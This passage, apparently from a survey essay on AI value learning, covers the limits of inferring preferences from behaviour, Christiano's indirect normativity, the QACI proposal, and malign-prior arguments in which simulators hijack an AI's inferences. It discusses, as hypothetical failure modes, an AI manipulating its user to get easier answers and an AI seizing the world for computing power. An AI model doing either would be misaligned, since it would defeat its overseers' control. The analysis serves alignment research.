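An AI can't rewire its makers, but it could run such experiments inside its hypotheses. Two hypotheses that fit all past input may still give different results for an experiment that nobody has performed. Someone also has to choose the model's variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can affect whether the same part of a system counts as a decision, a goal or neither. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their algorithm finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another that is essentially the same. It proposes measuring the degree of goal-directedness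 instead.

A more specific problem for value learning is that the algorithm labels a person and a robot as one agent when they share the same goal. An AI that had learned its makers' values would share their goals, so the better it did its job, the harder it would be for the algorithm to distinguish it from the people it serves. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this in later work. Even with the fix, their test would pick out a firm that adjusts its prices, or an alien superintelligence, as readily as a human being.

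### Why behaviour does not determine what a person wants

Even if the AI has found the right person and knows what she would do in every possible situation, it couldn't deduce what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Her policy is the complete record of what she would do. They explain it with a reward function, which gives how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, bias and error. The AI has to work out the reward function and the planner from the policy.

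Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

The same problem arises with less strange planners. Suppose Anna values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and always picks the drink she values most. Boris values coffee at minus 1 and tea at 0, and always picks the drink he values least. Both always order coffee. In general, a perfectly rational agent with reward R and a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward minus R make the same choice in every situation. An AI that mistook Anna for someone like Boris would infer that she dislikes coffee, and would take it away in trying to give her what she wants.

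Although Boris seems absurd, a preference for simple explanations does not rule him out. We can turn a description of Anna into a description of Boris by swapping "highest" for "lowest" and adding a minus sign. If these changes add three bits, the universal prior still assigns a probability of one in nine to the exact opposite of what Anna wants, and observing more of her choices cannot reduce it.

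Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of minus 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else

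These pairs are close to the simplest possible, assuming a reasonable programming language. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. Each pair on the list can't be much more complex than the policy either, because it consists of the policy and a few short instructions. If the AI accepted the first pair, it would conclude that the person doesn't care about anything, and if it accepted the second, it would treat every mistake she makes as what she wanted.

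A realistic pair has to separate mistakes from wishes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include this bias and how large it is for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the realistic pair more complex than the three above, and that a penalty for computing time doesn't help.

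This last step is a conjecture, and it is the easiest part to dispute. The realistic pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy, if human behaviour really does come from something like wants and a planner. The same argument would also seem to rule out using simplicity in physics. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty void with a law that lists every event, yet most of us expect simplicity to favour the real laws of physics. But it would be surprising if the shortest program for a human brain divided neatly into a reward function and a planner. The comparison with physics also doesn't help us choose between R and minus R. A physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions in every experiment, but an AI that maximises the reward function does opposite things with R and minus R.

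### What the AI has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what a third person wants and when that person is making a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, and she calls his bet. She may want his money. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Examining her algorithm could distinguish them, since she estimates her chances from the cards if she wants the money and from Bob's behaviour if she wants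 to flatter him. But the AI would have to know which part of her brain represents the cards, and that also requires interpretation.

The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which we take towards people to predict them, from a "preference stance" that we take to find out what they want so that we can satisfy it. Another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, proposes extracting the normative assumptions that humans already make. A commenter objected that those assumptions are as hard to identify as the preferences. The objection is sound if the AI must infer the assumptions from behaviour. Designers could write some of them in by hand, though value learning was supposed to spare them that work.

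A related problem in philosophy, called radical interpretation, is whether someone who knew all the physical facts about a person could deduce what that person believes and desires. Some hope that representation theorems show this is possible. These theorems prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, we can deduce probabilities and utilities that represent the agent's beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that anyone who relies on the existing theorems must choose among three options, all incompatible with radical interpretation.

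De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and has misread the label. If the AI already knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he made a mistake. It can also infer some values from others. If Miriam doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine will prevent it, she probably values being vaccinated, even if nobody has ever seen her go to a clinic. This would help an AI predict what people want in situations that have never arisen. But it assumes that people choose what they expect will get them what they want. That is a very reasonable assumption about human beings, but if Miriam were anti-rational and chose what she expected to frustrate her desires, she would get vaccinated because she wanted the flu, and the same method would get all her values backwards.

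Some researchers doubt that a reward function is the right thing to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers and finds that most substitute "preferences" for values without defining values. A richer account of values might describe people better, but it would still have to explain how an AI can infer someone's values from their behavior.

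### The same behaviour with different values

An altered copy of a person can behave like the original for two reasons. The alteration might change only choices that haven't come up yet, or it might change the person's wants and planning together so that every choice stays the same. Suppose the simulators in world C made people hate music but also seek out the music they hate most. These people would go to the same concerts as people in world A and praise them in the same words. An AI that assumes people pursue what they want would conclude that both groups love music. It would be wrong about the people in C, but designers on Earth would have little reason to complain, because the AI would be acting on the original human values. Alterations that change only choices in new situations are more dangerous for those designers, since a powerful AI will create many new situations.

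World D shows the limits of any normative assumption written into an AI's code. The builders on both planets wrote the same code, so they gave their AIs the same assumptions. Suppose both species put off their work until the last night and then apologise for it. The humans mean their apologies and would like help to start earlier. In D the apology is a polite custom, and the other species delays because it enjoys the rush. If the code treats delay as a mistake, the AI helps the humans but deprives the other species of something it enjoys. If it treats delay as a preference, the AI in D gets it right, but the humans don't get the help they want.

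## Locating a particular person by matching recorded data

The builders in world D wrote the same code as Earth's builders, but they are far less likely to have kept the same records too. Designers on Earth could therefore give the AI a long recording and tell it to search each hypothesis for the place where the recording occurs, then learn from the person it finds there. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed using data about a person's brain. Tamsin Leake, of the alignment group Orthogonal, later proposed using a file of random bits on a person's computer.

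Both proposals pick out one person rather than a species, and leave it to that person to decide who else should count.

### A goal defined by one person's reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean telling an AI how to find out what is good, rather than what is good. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turns the idea into a mathematical definition. Designers collect data about one person's brain and define the person as the simplest model that fits the data. They also specify an ideal setting in which the modelled person can reflect for centuries. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the modelled person arrives at.

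*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is an exact number that nobody can calculate. Similarly, the AI would have to estimate what the person would conclude.

Christiano's later *Safe AI from question-answering* sets out the procedure in three steps for an AI that makes yes-or-no decisions. First, examples of the user's behaviour define the user as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Second, a simple interactive environment defines what it means for the user to think at great length, which may include growing smarter or simulating a whole civilisation. Finally, the user outputs 0 or 1, and the AI tries to predict which.

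Christiano thought the 2012 proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

Christiano already knew of several ways it could fail. The year before, in *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), he had warned that the simplest model of a person may be a model of the whole universe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing someone's brain separately takes a trillion bits. Describing the laws and starting state of a deterministic universe takes 10,000 bits, and specifying where the brain is in that universe takes another 1,000. The program that simulates the universe and reads off the brain is then much shorter, so the universal prior gives it far more weight.

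This program may predict the recorded data perfectly, but a problem arises when the designers want to move the person to a quiet study for a few centuries. Unlike a separate model of a brain, the universe program has no inputs through which they can supply new sights and sounds, because everything the person sees follows from the laws of physics. The recorded data don't determine what the program should output for a setting that never occurs.

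The other hazards involve deliberate interference. An agent with far more computing power might simulate the experiment and predict what the person will do. If it also controls the person's surroundings, it can choose the result without the person noticing. The person might also realise that others are using their behaviour as a specification, and act differently to influence those people. Christiano thought that a different measure of simplicity might remove one hazard or another, but he saw no general solution.

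### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Leake's proposal makes a virtue of the first hazard by searching through whole universes from the start. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* gives its full name as the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It works as follows:

1. A computer generates a random file, q, which may be several gigabytes long. A user reads it straight away.
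2. If the file looks random, the user has no question to answer. If it contains a question, the user has about a week to write an answer, r.
3. Some time later, the designers launch the AI.
4. In each hypothesis about the universe, the AI's goal refers to the place where q occurs. The definition replaces q with a real question, q′, and asks what the user would have answered.

In the real world the user sees only noise. The question appears only in the hypothetical version of that week, hence "counterfactual".

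The week-long interval comes before the AI's launch so that the AI can't tamper with it. Leake explains in a dialogue about the plan that an AI that could question a living user would manipulate the user, or the computer between them, to get whatever answer made its job easiest. Leake took the idea of serving a past version of the user from Vanessa Kosoy's work on precursors, which a later section covers.

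The first question is fixed in advance, for example "return a good scoring of actions". The user replies with a piece of mathematics that scores the AI's possible actions and can include further calls to QACI. These calls let users in different hypothetical weeks pass notes to one another and check each other's work, in case one of them has an accident. The AI then outputs one action, perhaps a single Linux command, and stops. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI.

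Orthogonal considers data an easier target than diamond, the substance in Soares's example. A definition of diamond has to remain valid whenever the AI changes its theory of physics. In QACI, the designers do not have to specify how a file is physically stored, because the definition covers every program that might read the file.

### The formula for finding a file

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define a function, Loc, that measures how strongly a hypothesis supports each possible location of a recording. They use their own shorthand for weighted sums. Written out in full, the weight of a location γ is

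Loc(γ) = Σ K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × 2^(−n) × S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (R(g) + R(f))

The sum runs over all suitable programs f and g, world-states ω and replacement strings b′.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | The recording to find, n bits long |
| ω | The complete state of the world at one moment |
| f | A program that splits a world-state into the recording and everything else |
| τ | Everything else in the world-state |
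| g | A program that rebuilds a world-state from τ and any string of n bits |
| b′ | A replacement for the recording; all 2^n possible replacements get equal weight |
| γ | The location: a function that takes any n-bit string and returns the world with that string in place of b |
| K(f, g \| ξ) | The weight of the two programs for being simple, given some shared information ξ |
| δ(ω) | The weight of the world-state, which should be higher if it is closer in time |
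| S | How much of their past the original world and the altered world have in common |
| R | The number of steps a program takes to run |

For example, suppose the world is a row of eight cells, 00101100, and the recording is 1011. One possible program f reads cells 3 to 6, which contain 1011, and puts the other four cells into τ. The matching program g can write any four bits b′ into cells 3 to 6. If b′ is 0110, the altered world is 00011000. The formula also requires f to read back whatever g has written, for every possible b′.

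K favours simple programs, R favours fast ones, and S favours replacements that leave history mostly unchanged. The shared information ξ might explain how to read the memory of a particular laptop. Each search then has to specify only a date and a range of memory, and the explanation counts against the hypothesis only once.

The complete definition applies this search several times. It starts with a hypothesis α, which specifies how a universe begins and how it develops. It searches α for a large body of data, μ1, that dates from before the question. Leake and Persson suggest including the AI's code, a description of the plan, a copy of a language model, and Wikipedia. The definition then looks in the future of μ1 for the random file q and for a second body of data, μ2, which dates from after the question but before the launch. It multiplies the weights:

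weight = P(α) × K(ξ) × Loc(μ1) × Loc(q) × Loc(μ2)

It counts only combinations in which μ2 comes after q. Finally, it replaces q with q′ and searches the future of the altered world for the answer.

A short answer would appear by chance all over the universe, so the user attaches a signature, a long string that a computer calculates from the question and answer. Calculating it requires more computation than the AI or f and g can carry out. The AI's score for an action is either an average over all locations or the result of a bargaining rule that limits threats between the different scoring functions.

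### Accidental matches and deliberate copies

Whether a recording identifies one place depends first on its length. Suppose a universe offers 2^400 combinations of a place and a way of encoding data there. A random recording of 1,000 bits matches any given combination with probability 2^−1,000. The expected number of accidental matches is therefore

2^400 × 2^−1,000 = 2^−600

This is less than one in 10^180. A 300-bit recording would have about 2^100 accidental matches, and a 400-bit recording would have about one.

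The recording has to be random as well as long. The first thousand binary digits of pi probably occur on every planet with mathematicians.

The calculation also assumes that the encodings do not depend on the recording. In the toy world, f could read cells 4 to 7, which contain 0110, and flip three of the four bits to get 1011. With the right list of flips, f could turn any thousand bits of a rock into the file. But a program that does this must include the list, which takes about 1,000 bits, whereas the true location takes only about 400, so such programs are negligible under K. Similarly, Leake keeps the observations out of ξ because f could otherwise return them as constants without finding them in the world.

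Leake calls such errors "naive" mislocations. They include what she calls Boltzmann blobs, strings that match purely by chance. She hopes the scores from wrong locations will amount to noise and the scores from the right location will outweigh them in the average.

Some naive errors may do more harm. Suppose f finds an automatic backup of the file instead of the copy the user opens. The backup matches perfectly, but replacing it changes nothing on the user's screen, so the user sees noise and writes no answer. Leake and Persson rescale the answers at each location to a total of one, so that a location doesn't lose weight because its answer is hard to find. The backup therefore keeps its full share of the average, and that share goes to any stray strings that pass for a signed answer. S doesn't obviously protect against this, since changing a backup hardly disturbs history.

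In an "adversarial" mislocation, someone makes the matching file on purpose, for reasons the next section explains. A longer file gives no protection, because anyone who has it can copy all of it. If there are 999 copies with the same weight as the original, the original has a thousandth of the total weight, whether the file has a thousand bits or a billion.

Leake asks whether aliens could forge any recording without seeing it if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, meaning that every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Suppose they toss 1,000 quantum coins and build a fake interval around the result. They match Earth's file in only one branch out of 2^1,000. But if Earth's file also came from quantum coins, only one in 2^1,000 branches of Earth's history contains it. Longer files make the fake and the original rarer by the same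 factor. Wikipedia should help more than a random file, because human writers are much more likely than coins to produce it.

### Looking only before the first AI

Leake's main defence against forgers is to use only the interval before the first instance of the AI. After its launch, an AI could fill its whole future with fake questions and answers that are easy to find, but the definition would ignore them.

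The published formula only partly implements this. It requires the question to come before μ2 but has no such requirement for the answer. Instead, for each pair of programs f and g, it uses only the matching world-states with the highest δ, which should be those closest in time. The user's answer appears within a week, so the formula should select it over a fake from the distant future.

However, the formula makes this choice separately for each pair of programs. A fake in a different format needs a different f, so the formula adds it to the total with a smaller δ instead of discarding it. In the model of physics that Leake and Persson sketch, the weight of a later state falls with the square of the number of steps, so a fake a thousand times as far in the future would count for about a millionth as much. One of their suggested versions of K divides a program's weight by about four for each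 extra bit. A format that takes ten fewer bits to describe would cancel this penalty, and a forger can choose a very simple one.

Someone might also launch a dangerous AI during the hypothetical week, even if nobody did in the real one, because replacing the file changes what happens afterwards. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem.

Even a perfect rule about time would not stop someone who simulates the whole history. A simulation of Earth contains μ1, the question, the answer, μ2 and the AI's launch, all in the right order, so the simulated interval passes the test. The definition also cannot favour whichever interval happened first, because separate universes have no common clock. The rule is still useful against forgers who start work after the launch in the same universe, including the AI itself.

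### Both proposals in the four worlds

The table shows whom each search would find if the AI had the recording from ordinary Earth in all four worlds.

| World | Data about a person's brain | A random file on a person's computer |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary Earth | The person the designers chose | The user |
| B: a faithful simulation | A simulated person with the same values | A simulated user with the same values |
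| C: an altered simulation | An altered person, if the data don't reveal the changes | An altered user |
| D: another planet | Probably nobody, if the data are detailed | Nobody, barring an astronomical coincidence |

Both recordings deal with D much better than the pointer "whoever typed the input" does. In practice the builders in D would have recorded one of their own people or generated a different file, so their AI would find them and Earth's AI would find someone on Earth. Neither planet's designers would have to tell the AI what "human" means. A short record of someone's behaviour could still fit a member of the other species, so the brain data have to be extensive.

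In C, brain data have an advantage over a random file if they are detailed enough to show what the person cares about, because simulators can't change those values without changing the data. A random file contains no information about the user's mind, so it would stay the same if simulators changed the user's values. Adding Wikipedia helps only if the simulators' changes would have affected what people wrote. But the brain data lose much of their advantage if the simplest model that fits them is a universe containing the simulators, who could then control what the modelled person thinks next.

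### Whether an AI could compute the goal

People new to QACI often object that no computer could simulate every possible universe. *The formal goal is a pointer* replies that the goal only has to point to our values, and that the AI can work out what they are. Leake gives the example of guessing whether someone in the room is thinking about his father or the Pope's uncle. An exact answer might require the whole history of the universe, but anyone who knows him can make a good guess.

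This is a good reply to the claim that an uncomputable goal is meaningless, but it doesn't show that the AI's guesses will be accurate enough. Nobody can run centuries of reflection to check a prediction about them, and *Safe AI from question-answering* points out that for the same reason nobody can train an AI on examples. Christiano thought a failure would probably be harmless because the system wouldn't work.

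Leake worries more about the AI itself. If it could, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for improving its guess. She therefore wants to isolate it so thoroughly that its single action is its only influence on the world. One reader of the dialogue objected that an AI under these constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it could do anything useful. The reader would prefer a system that becomes useful gradually, so that people could make it only as capable as necessary.

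### What it means to replace the question

The altered world also needs a consistent history. If a random generator produced q and someone then overwrote it with q′, the generator's log might still contain q, and the user might suspect a break-in. If the generator used quantum randomness, a neater interpretation is that the altered world is another branch, in which the generator produced q′. The term S favours such worlds because they share a past with the original.

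In either case, a user who opens the file and finds a clear question in English has strong evidence that they are hypothetical, since random bits almost never produce one. *Safe AI from question-answering* raises a similar worry, that the modelled user may decide they are in a simulation and start to behave erratically. A character in Leake's dialogue replies that people who understand their situation would keep helping the outside world, and that she could do it herself. Designers could partly test this by secretly planting questions in real files, though this would show only how someone spends one such week, not what thousands of linked weeks would produce.

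### Relying on one person

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to having a "philosopher-sovereign" at all, and argues that choices about how to model one are also moral choices. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes people care about others. A small choice of this kind could change the conclusion reached after centuries of reflection. QACI avoids some of these choices because its user spends an ordinary week in an ordinary body, but designers still have to choose the user, the question and the length of the interval.

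Small errors in the user's conclusion may also have large effects. The same essay warns that maximising an approximately correct utility function can give very different results from maximising the correct one. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which Christiano's proposal inspired, describes how a search through all possible futures would eventually find worlds that pass every test we set but are terrible. Leake reduces one version of this danger by fixing the first question, so the AI can't search for a question that manipulates the user.

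Orthogonal accepts that QACI gives one user a great deal of power, but doesn't consider this a problem because the aim is to carry out that user's values. If the user wanted as much diamond as possible, QACI would produce diamond. Leake expects a reasonable user to ask for something less personal, such as a world in which everyone can reflect on their values and choose which to keep. She sees QACI as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

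How much the choice of user matters depends partly on whether different people would end up with the same values. A commenter on *all we need is a pointer* saw a 60 percent chance that almost everyone would, including Mao Zedong and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. If people's values would still differ, the commenter wrote, the only certain way to get your own values is to be the user.

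The user also needs more than good values. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes leaving the user to choose a decision theory and work out how an AI should reason about a world that contains it, and a kind and fair-minded user could still get either wrong.

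## Why the best-fitting model may contain simulated people with altered values

Choosing a good user doesn't help if the AI finds somebody else's altered simulation of that user, as happens in world C. In malign simulation hypotheses like C, other agents simulate the AI and its makers to influence what the AI concludes or does. In 2016 Christiano argued that such hypotheses could hold most of the weight in the universal prior whenever someone uses it to make an important decision.

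### Christiano's argument

The universal prior gives weight to every program, including programs that simulate other universes. Christiano asks what the inhabitants of those universes might do, and he doesn't assume that such agents live in our universe.

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Christiano expects that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, needs only two to four internal states to produce a rich universe. If life can spread there, it will eventually control much of it.
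2. The program also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading its predictions off the simulated universe. The rule can be as short as "report the state of this cell every thousand steps".
3. Some inhabitants work out their own physics, notice that their universe has a short program, and realise that their actions affect the universal prior. If someone in another universe relies on the prior, they can influence that person's decisions.
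4. They search for such people by simulating other universes. When they find an AI whose predictions will guide an important decision, they write the AI's input onto the output channels that seem most likely to matter. Their program now fits the AI's data.
5. They keep predicting correctly until the decision arrives, and then change the output to suit themselves.

Every condition lowers the weight of the hypothesis. If only one civilisation in a thousand does any of this, the weight falls by a factor of a thousand, which is the same as making the program about 10 bits longer.

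Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for years and then stops need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the switch into it. The program contains only the simulators' physics and an output channel, and the simulators themselves come up with the plan to switch.

To predict what a camera or keyboard will send, the honest program has to specify our universe and then pick out one device on one planet, so it isn't very short either. The simulators' program only has to be shorter than that.

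The learner's error bounds offer little protection, because the simulators need only one error, at a time of their choosing.

### Xu's estimates in bits

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates the length of a program that simulates a simple universe containing intelligent life. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is either alive or dead. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu thinks that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit into an 8-by-8 square, which takes 8 bytes, and that an output channel might take 2. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

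Xu guesses that by the time anyone used the prior for an important decision, the learner's observations would contain at least a million bytes of information. Every program that still fitted those observations would be about that long, and the description of the simulators' universe would take up only a tiny part of each program.

Simulators can also concentrate on the learners they have the best chance of influencing. Description lengths depend on the programming language, and some learners use a language in which the simulators' universe has an especially short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language. By ignoring the others, simulators can give these universes a million to a billion times as much weight, an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest adds about 10 bits. More data would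 not remove these advantages, because the honest program and the simulators' program predict the same data until the simulators intervene. This is true even if learners with different languages converge in the way Neth discusses.

Only the lengths of the Game of Life programs come from real programs. The other figures (a million bytes, one in a million to one in a billion, and one in a thousand) are guesses, and Xu presents them as such. Nobody has found a Game of Life starting pattern that produces intelligent life, let alone one that fits into an 8-by-8 square.

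An extra 16 bytes is a large penalty even beside a million bytes. It is 128 bits, so it divides a program's weight by 2^128 however long the rest of the program is. The simulators must save more than 128 bits elsewhere. The table shows how they might, using Xu's 16 bytes and 10 bits for the one civilisation in a thousand that tries. The other numbers are invented. The table assumes that the simulators choose which universes to simulate with roughly the same probabilities as the prior.

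| What the program has to specify | Ordinary Earth | Earth simulated from another universe |
|---|---|---|
| The laws and starting state of Earth's universe | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| The simulators' universe and its output channel | none | 128 bits |
| That its inhabitants decide to do this | none | 10 bits |
| Which place in Earth's universe the input comes from | 300 bits | 40 bits |
| Total | 10,300 bits | 10,178 bits |

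The last part of the two programs differs in length because the honest program must pick out one keyboard from all the places in the universe, and 300 bits are enough to choose among about 10^90 places. The simulators look only at places where an AI is informing an important decision, and if there are a trillion of those, 40 bits are enough. In total, the program for the simulated Earth is 122 bits shorter, so the AI favours it by more than 10^36 to 1.

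But if the simulators' universe takes 1,000 bytes, the other end of Xu's range, its program is 7,750 bits longer than the honest one and has practically no weight. Saving 20 to 30 bits through the choice of language would change neither result. Xu suggests that a learner could protect itself by basing its choice of language on precise details of its own history, which simulators would find hard to reproduce. This would remove the 20 to 30 bit saving, but not the larger uncertainty about how many bytes the simulators' universe takes.

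### How an AI could end up serving "mumans"

A commenter on Christiano's post applied the argument to value learning. Suppose an AI infers what people want from what they do (inverse reinforcement learning), and a distant superintelligence called Mu has a strong motive to simulate that AI. The AI may conclude that the apparent human it is observing is really a "muman", a being that has Mu's values and pretends to be human in order to take over the learning process.

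Suppose Mu wants to fill space with crystals, and for ten years a woman tells the AI that she wants her children to be safe. She may be a human who means it, or a muman who says it because a human would, and who will ask for crystals once the AI is powerful enough to make them. Both hypotheses predict every sentence she has typed, so the ten years of conversation don't change their relative odds. If the AI began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the muman, it still gives Mu's values a weight of 80 percent.

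In this way, an AI on ordinary Earth could come to believe that it is in world C. The woman is human and will never ask for crystals. But the AI could start making them while she is still talking about her children, because it has already worked out from Mu's motives what a muman wants.

Mistaken beliefs of this kind do less harm in everyday forecasting. If simulators make the learner predict snow in July and no snow falls, the learner discards the hypothesis that contains them the next day. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a harder case, in which people ask a learner to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They can't check the prediction until the year is over, and they may have acted on it by then. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, a modelled person reflects for centuries, and no one could ever check the prediction.

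Xu considers a case where humanity, in desperation, uses the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the whole future. Simulators would care about such an important decision, so the function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. Human values might still be partly represented if the civilisations involved bargained with one another.

Another commenter asked why the AI on Earth couldn't just ignore simulation hypotheses, since Mu can tamper with the simulated people but has no access to the real ones. An AI that already knew its goal could act as if nobody were simulating it, as the next section discusses. But a value learner doesn't yet know its goal, and its designers would have to define which hypotheses to ignore. When the commenter heard that nobody knew how to write such a definition, he agreed that he had missed this difficulty.

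### Goals that refer to the causes of the input

Yudkowsky gives a related warning in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Suppose an AI has the goal of doing what its programmers mean. It identifies them as the cause of the keystrokes it receives, builds a model of them, and does what the modeled programmers want. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of this AI, each with fake programmers at a fake keyboard. If the AI can't tell itself apart from the copies, the most probable cause of its keystrokes is whatever the superintelligence chose to simulate. Rolf Nelson had earlier suggested that a friendly AI could run simulations in the same way to influence an unfriendly one.

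According to Arbital, the trick works by default if the AI reasons about what causes its input, if it expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to reason as if their choices could influence its beliefs, and if its goal depends on its beliefs about its environment. A goal that points to "whoever typed the input" meets the last condition. A distant superintelligence would rather make the AI expect simulations than actually run them, since the harm comes from what the AI believes. But running them would take very few resources compared with everything an AI on Earth might one day control.

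This warning relies on the number of copies, whereas Christiano's argument relies on description lengths, and the two can give very different probabilities. An AI that considers itself equally likely to be any of a trillion simulated copies or the one original puts the odds that it is simulated at a trillion to one. Under the universal prior, specifying one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, which divides each copy's weight by about a trillion, so all the copies together have about the same weight as a single simulation. Which method is right depends on assumptions about how an observer should assign probabilities to being each of its possible copies.

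Christiano, commenting on the Arbital page, distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few errors because it believes it is in a simulation, and people correct them. Designers then have to make sure that a few errors can't do serious damage, even if every part of the system makes them at once. In the strong form, the AI is 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano regarded this as a failure of learning, because a good learner should notice the pattern after a hundred wrong predictions that the simulators were about to intervene.

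Yudkowsky answered that the belief might be true. If a superintelligence runs a million copies, most AIs with this evidence are simulated, and a method that removes only false beliefs won't remove this one. Christiano's reply also has a gap when applied to mumans, because simulators who never intervene before the decisive moment give the AI no failed predictions to learn from.

Yudkowsky would rather the AI didn't think about distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* adds that an AI that does so might give in to blackmail, or create suffering minds while imagining an alien civilisation. It says that no known task requires a limited AI to think about aliens. But any curious AI might wonder why we haven't met any, so designers would have to block a natural question. Arbital also suggests designing the AI so that a belief about its environment can't lead to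 catastrophe without a check through a direct input, such as a switch that the programmers can press.

### Whether simulators would go to the trouble

Simulators who want to influence an AI on Earth have to search an enormous number of universes and then reproduce the AI's input. They could use the same computing power for things they care about directly, such as creating happy copies of themselves.

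Xu replies that they do much of this work only once and can then use the results to influence many universes. A civilisation with vast computing power might also need only a small share of it to simulate simpler universes. Christiano conceded in one exchange that simulating exact historical detail could take a great deal of computation. If predicting the AI's input requires the real contents of every library on Earth, rough simulations will fail and the true universal prior might be harmless. He thought this would not protect an AI that only reasons about the prior, because it couldn't check whether a simulation got the history right.

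The objection concerns the simulators' budget, so it applies equally to a learner with limited computing power. Such a learner also has its own defence, a speed prior, which penalises long computations as well as long programs. Each doubling of the running time adds about one bit to the penalty, so the simulated Earth in the table above would lose its 122-bit lead if it took 2^122 times as long to run as the honest program. But an honest program that simulates the universe from the beginning of time is also extremely slow. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can run slower programs. For example, it might search for a neural network to make its predictions. Searching only for fast networks could take longer, so the program may save time overall by accepting a slower one. That network could then use its extra running time to gain influence over the prior.

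Competition between simulators may not deter them all. If a hundred civilisations with different aims all try to influence the same decision, each may expect to achieve nothing and not bother. But Xu argues that weight falls exponentially with program length, so the civilisation with the simplest universe may dominate. Even a hundred equal civilisations could each try with a probability of 1 percent, or agree on a compromise. They could not communicate, so they would have to do this by reasoning about one another's choices.

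Cancellation between simulators with different goals would also help a value learner less than a forecaster. If some simulators want a forecast to be too high and others want it too low, their average may be about right. But if one group wants crystals and another wants spirals, the average is a world with some of each and little of what humans want. A learner with limited computing power has the same problem if it gives weight to many kinds of simulators.

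If everybody realises that the prior is malign and refuses to use it, simulators have nobody to influence, so they have no reason to try. Xu points out that this argument fails if some people use the prior without noticing the danger. Builders of an ordinary AI with a similar weakness might not notice it either.

### Whether simulators could control the output

The simulators may be unable to control the simplest output channels. For example, a program that reads one cell of the Game of Life from the first moment prints a long string before any life evolves. Xu, following Christiano, replies that the honest program has a similar problem, because it must start reading when somebody turns on the keyboard. Large numbers can have short descriptions, so specifying a late start need not make the program much longer. If some channels run too fast for anyone to control, the simulators can use slower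 ones.

Michael Cohen raised a deeper objection in a reply to Christiano. A Turing machine writes its output on a separate tape that has no effect on the universe it simulates, so the inhabitants can't find out what is written there. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each. TheChance of guessing them all correctly is one in 3^80, equivalent to about 127 bits. Cohen also thought that simulators who believed in this scheme would be reluctant to change the output, because they would expect their own universe to stop running once its predictions failed.

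Christiano answered that the simulators don't have to guess the whole set. Most possible output rules produce garbage and can be ignored. Among the rest, a rule that reads a particular hard drive on ancient Earth is very odd. A rule that reads the most energetic events in the universe, or the most frequently repeated pattern, is simpler, and the simulators can control many such features at once.

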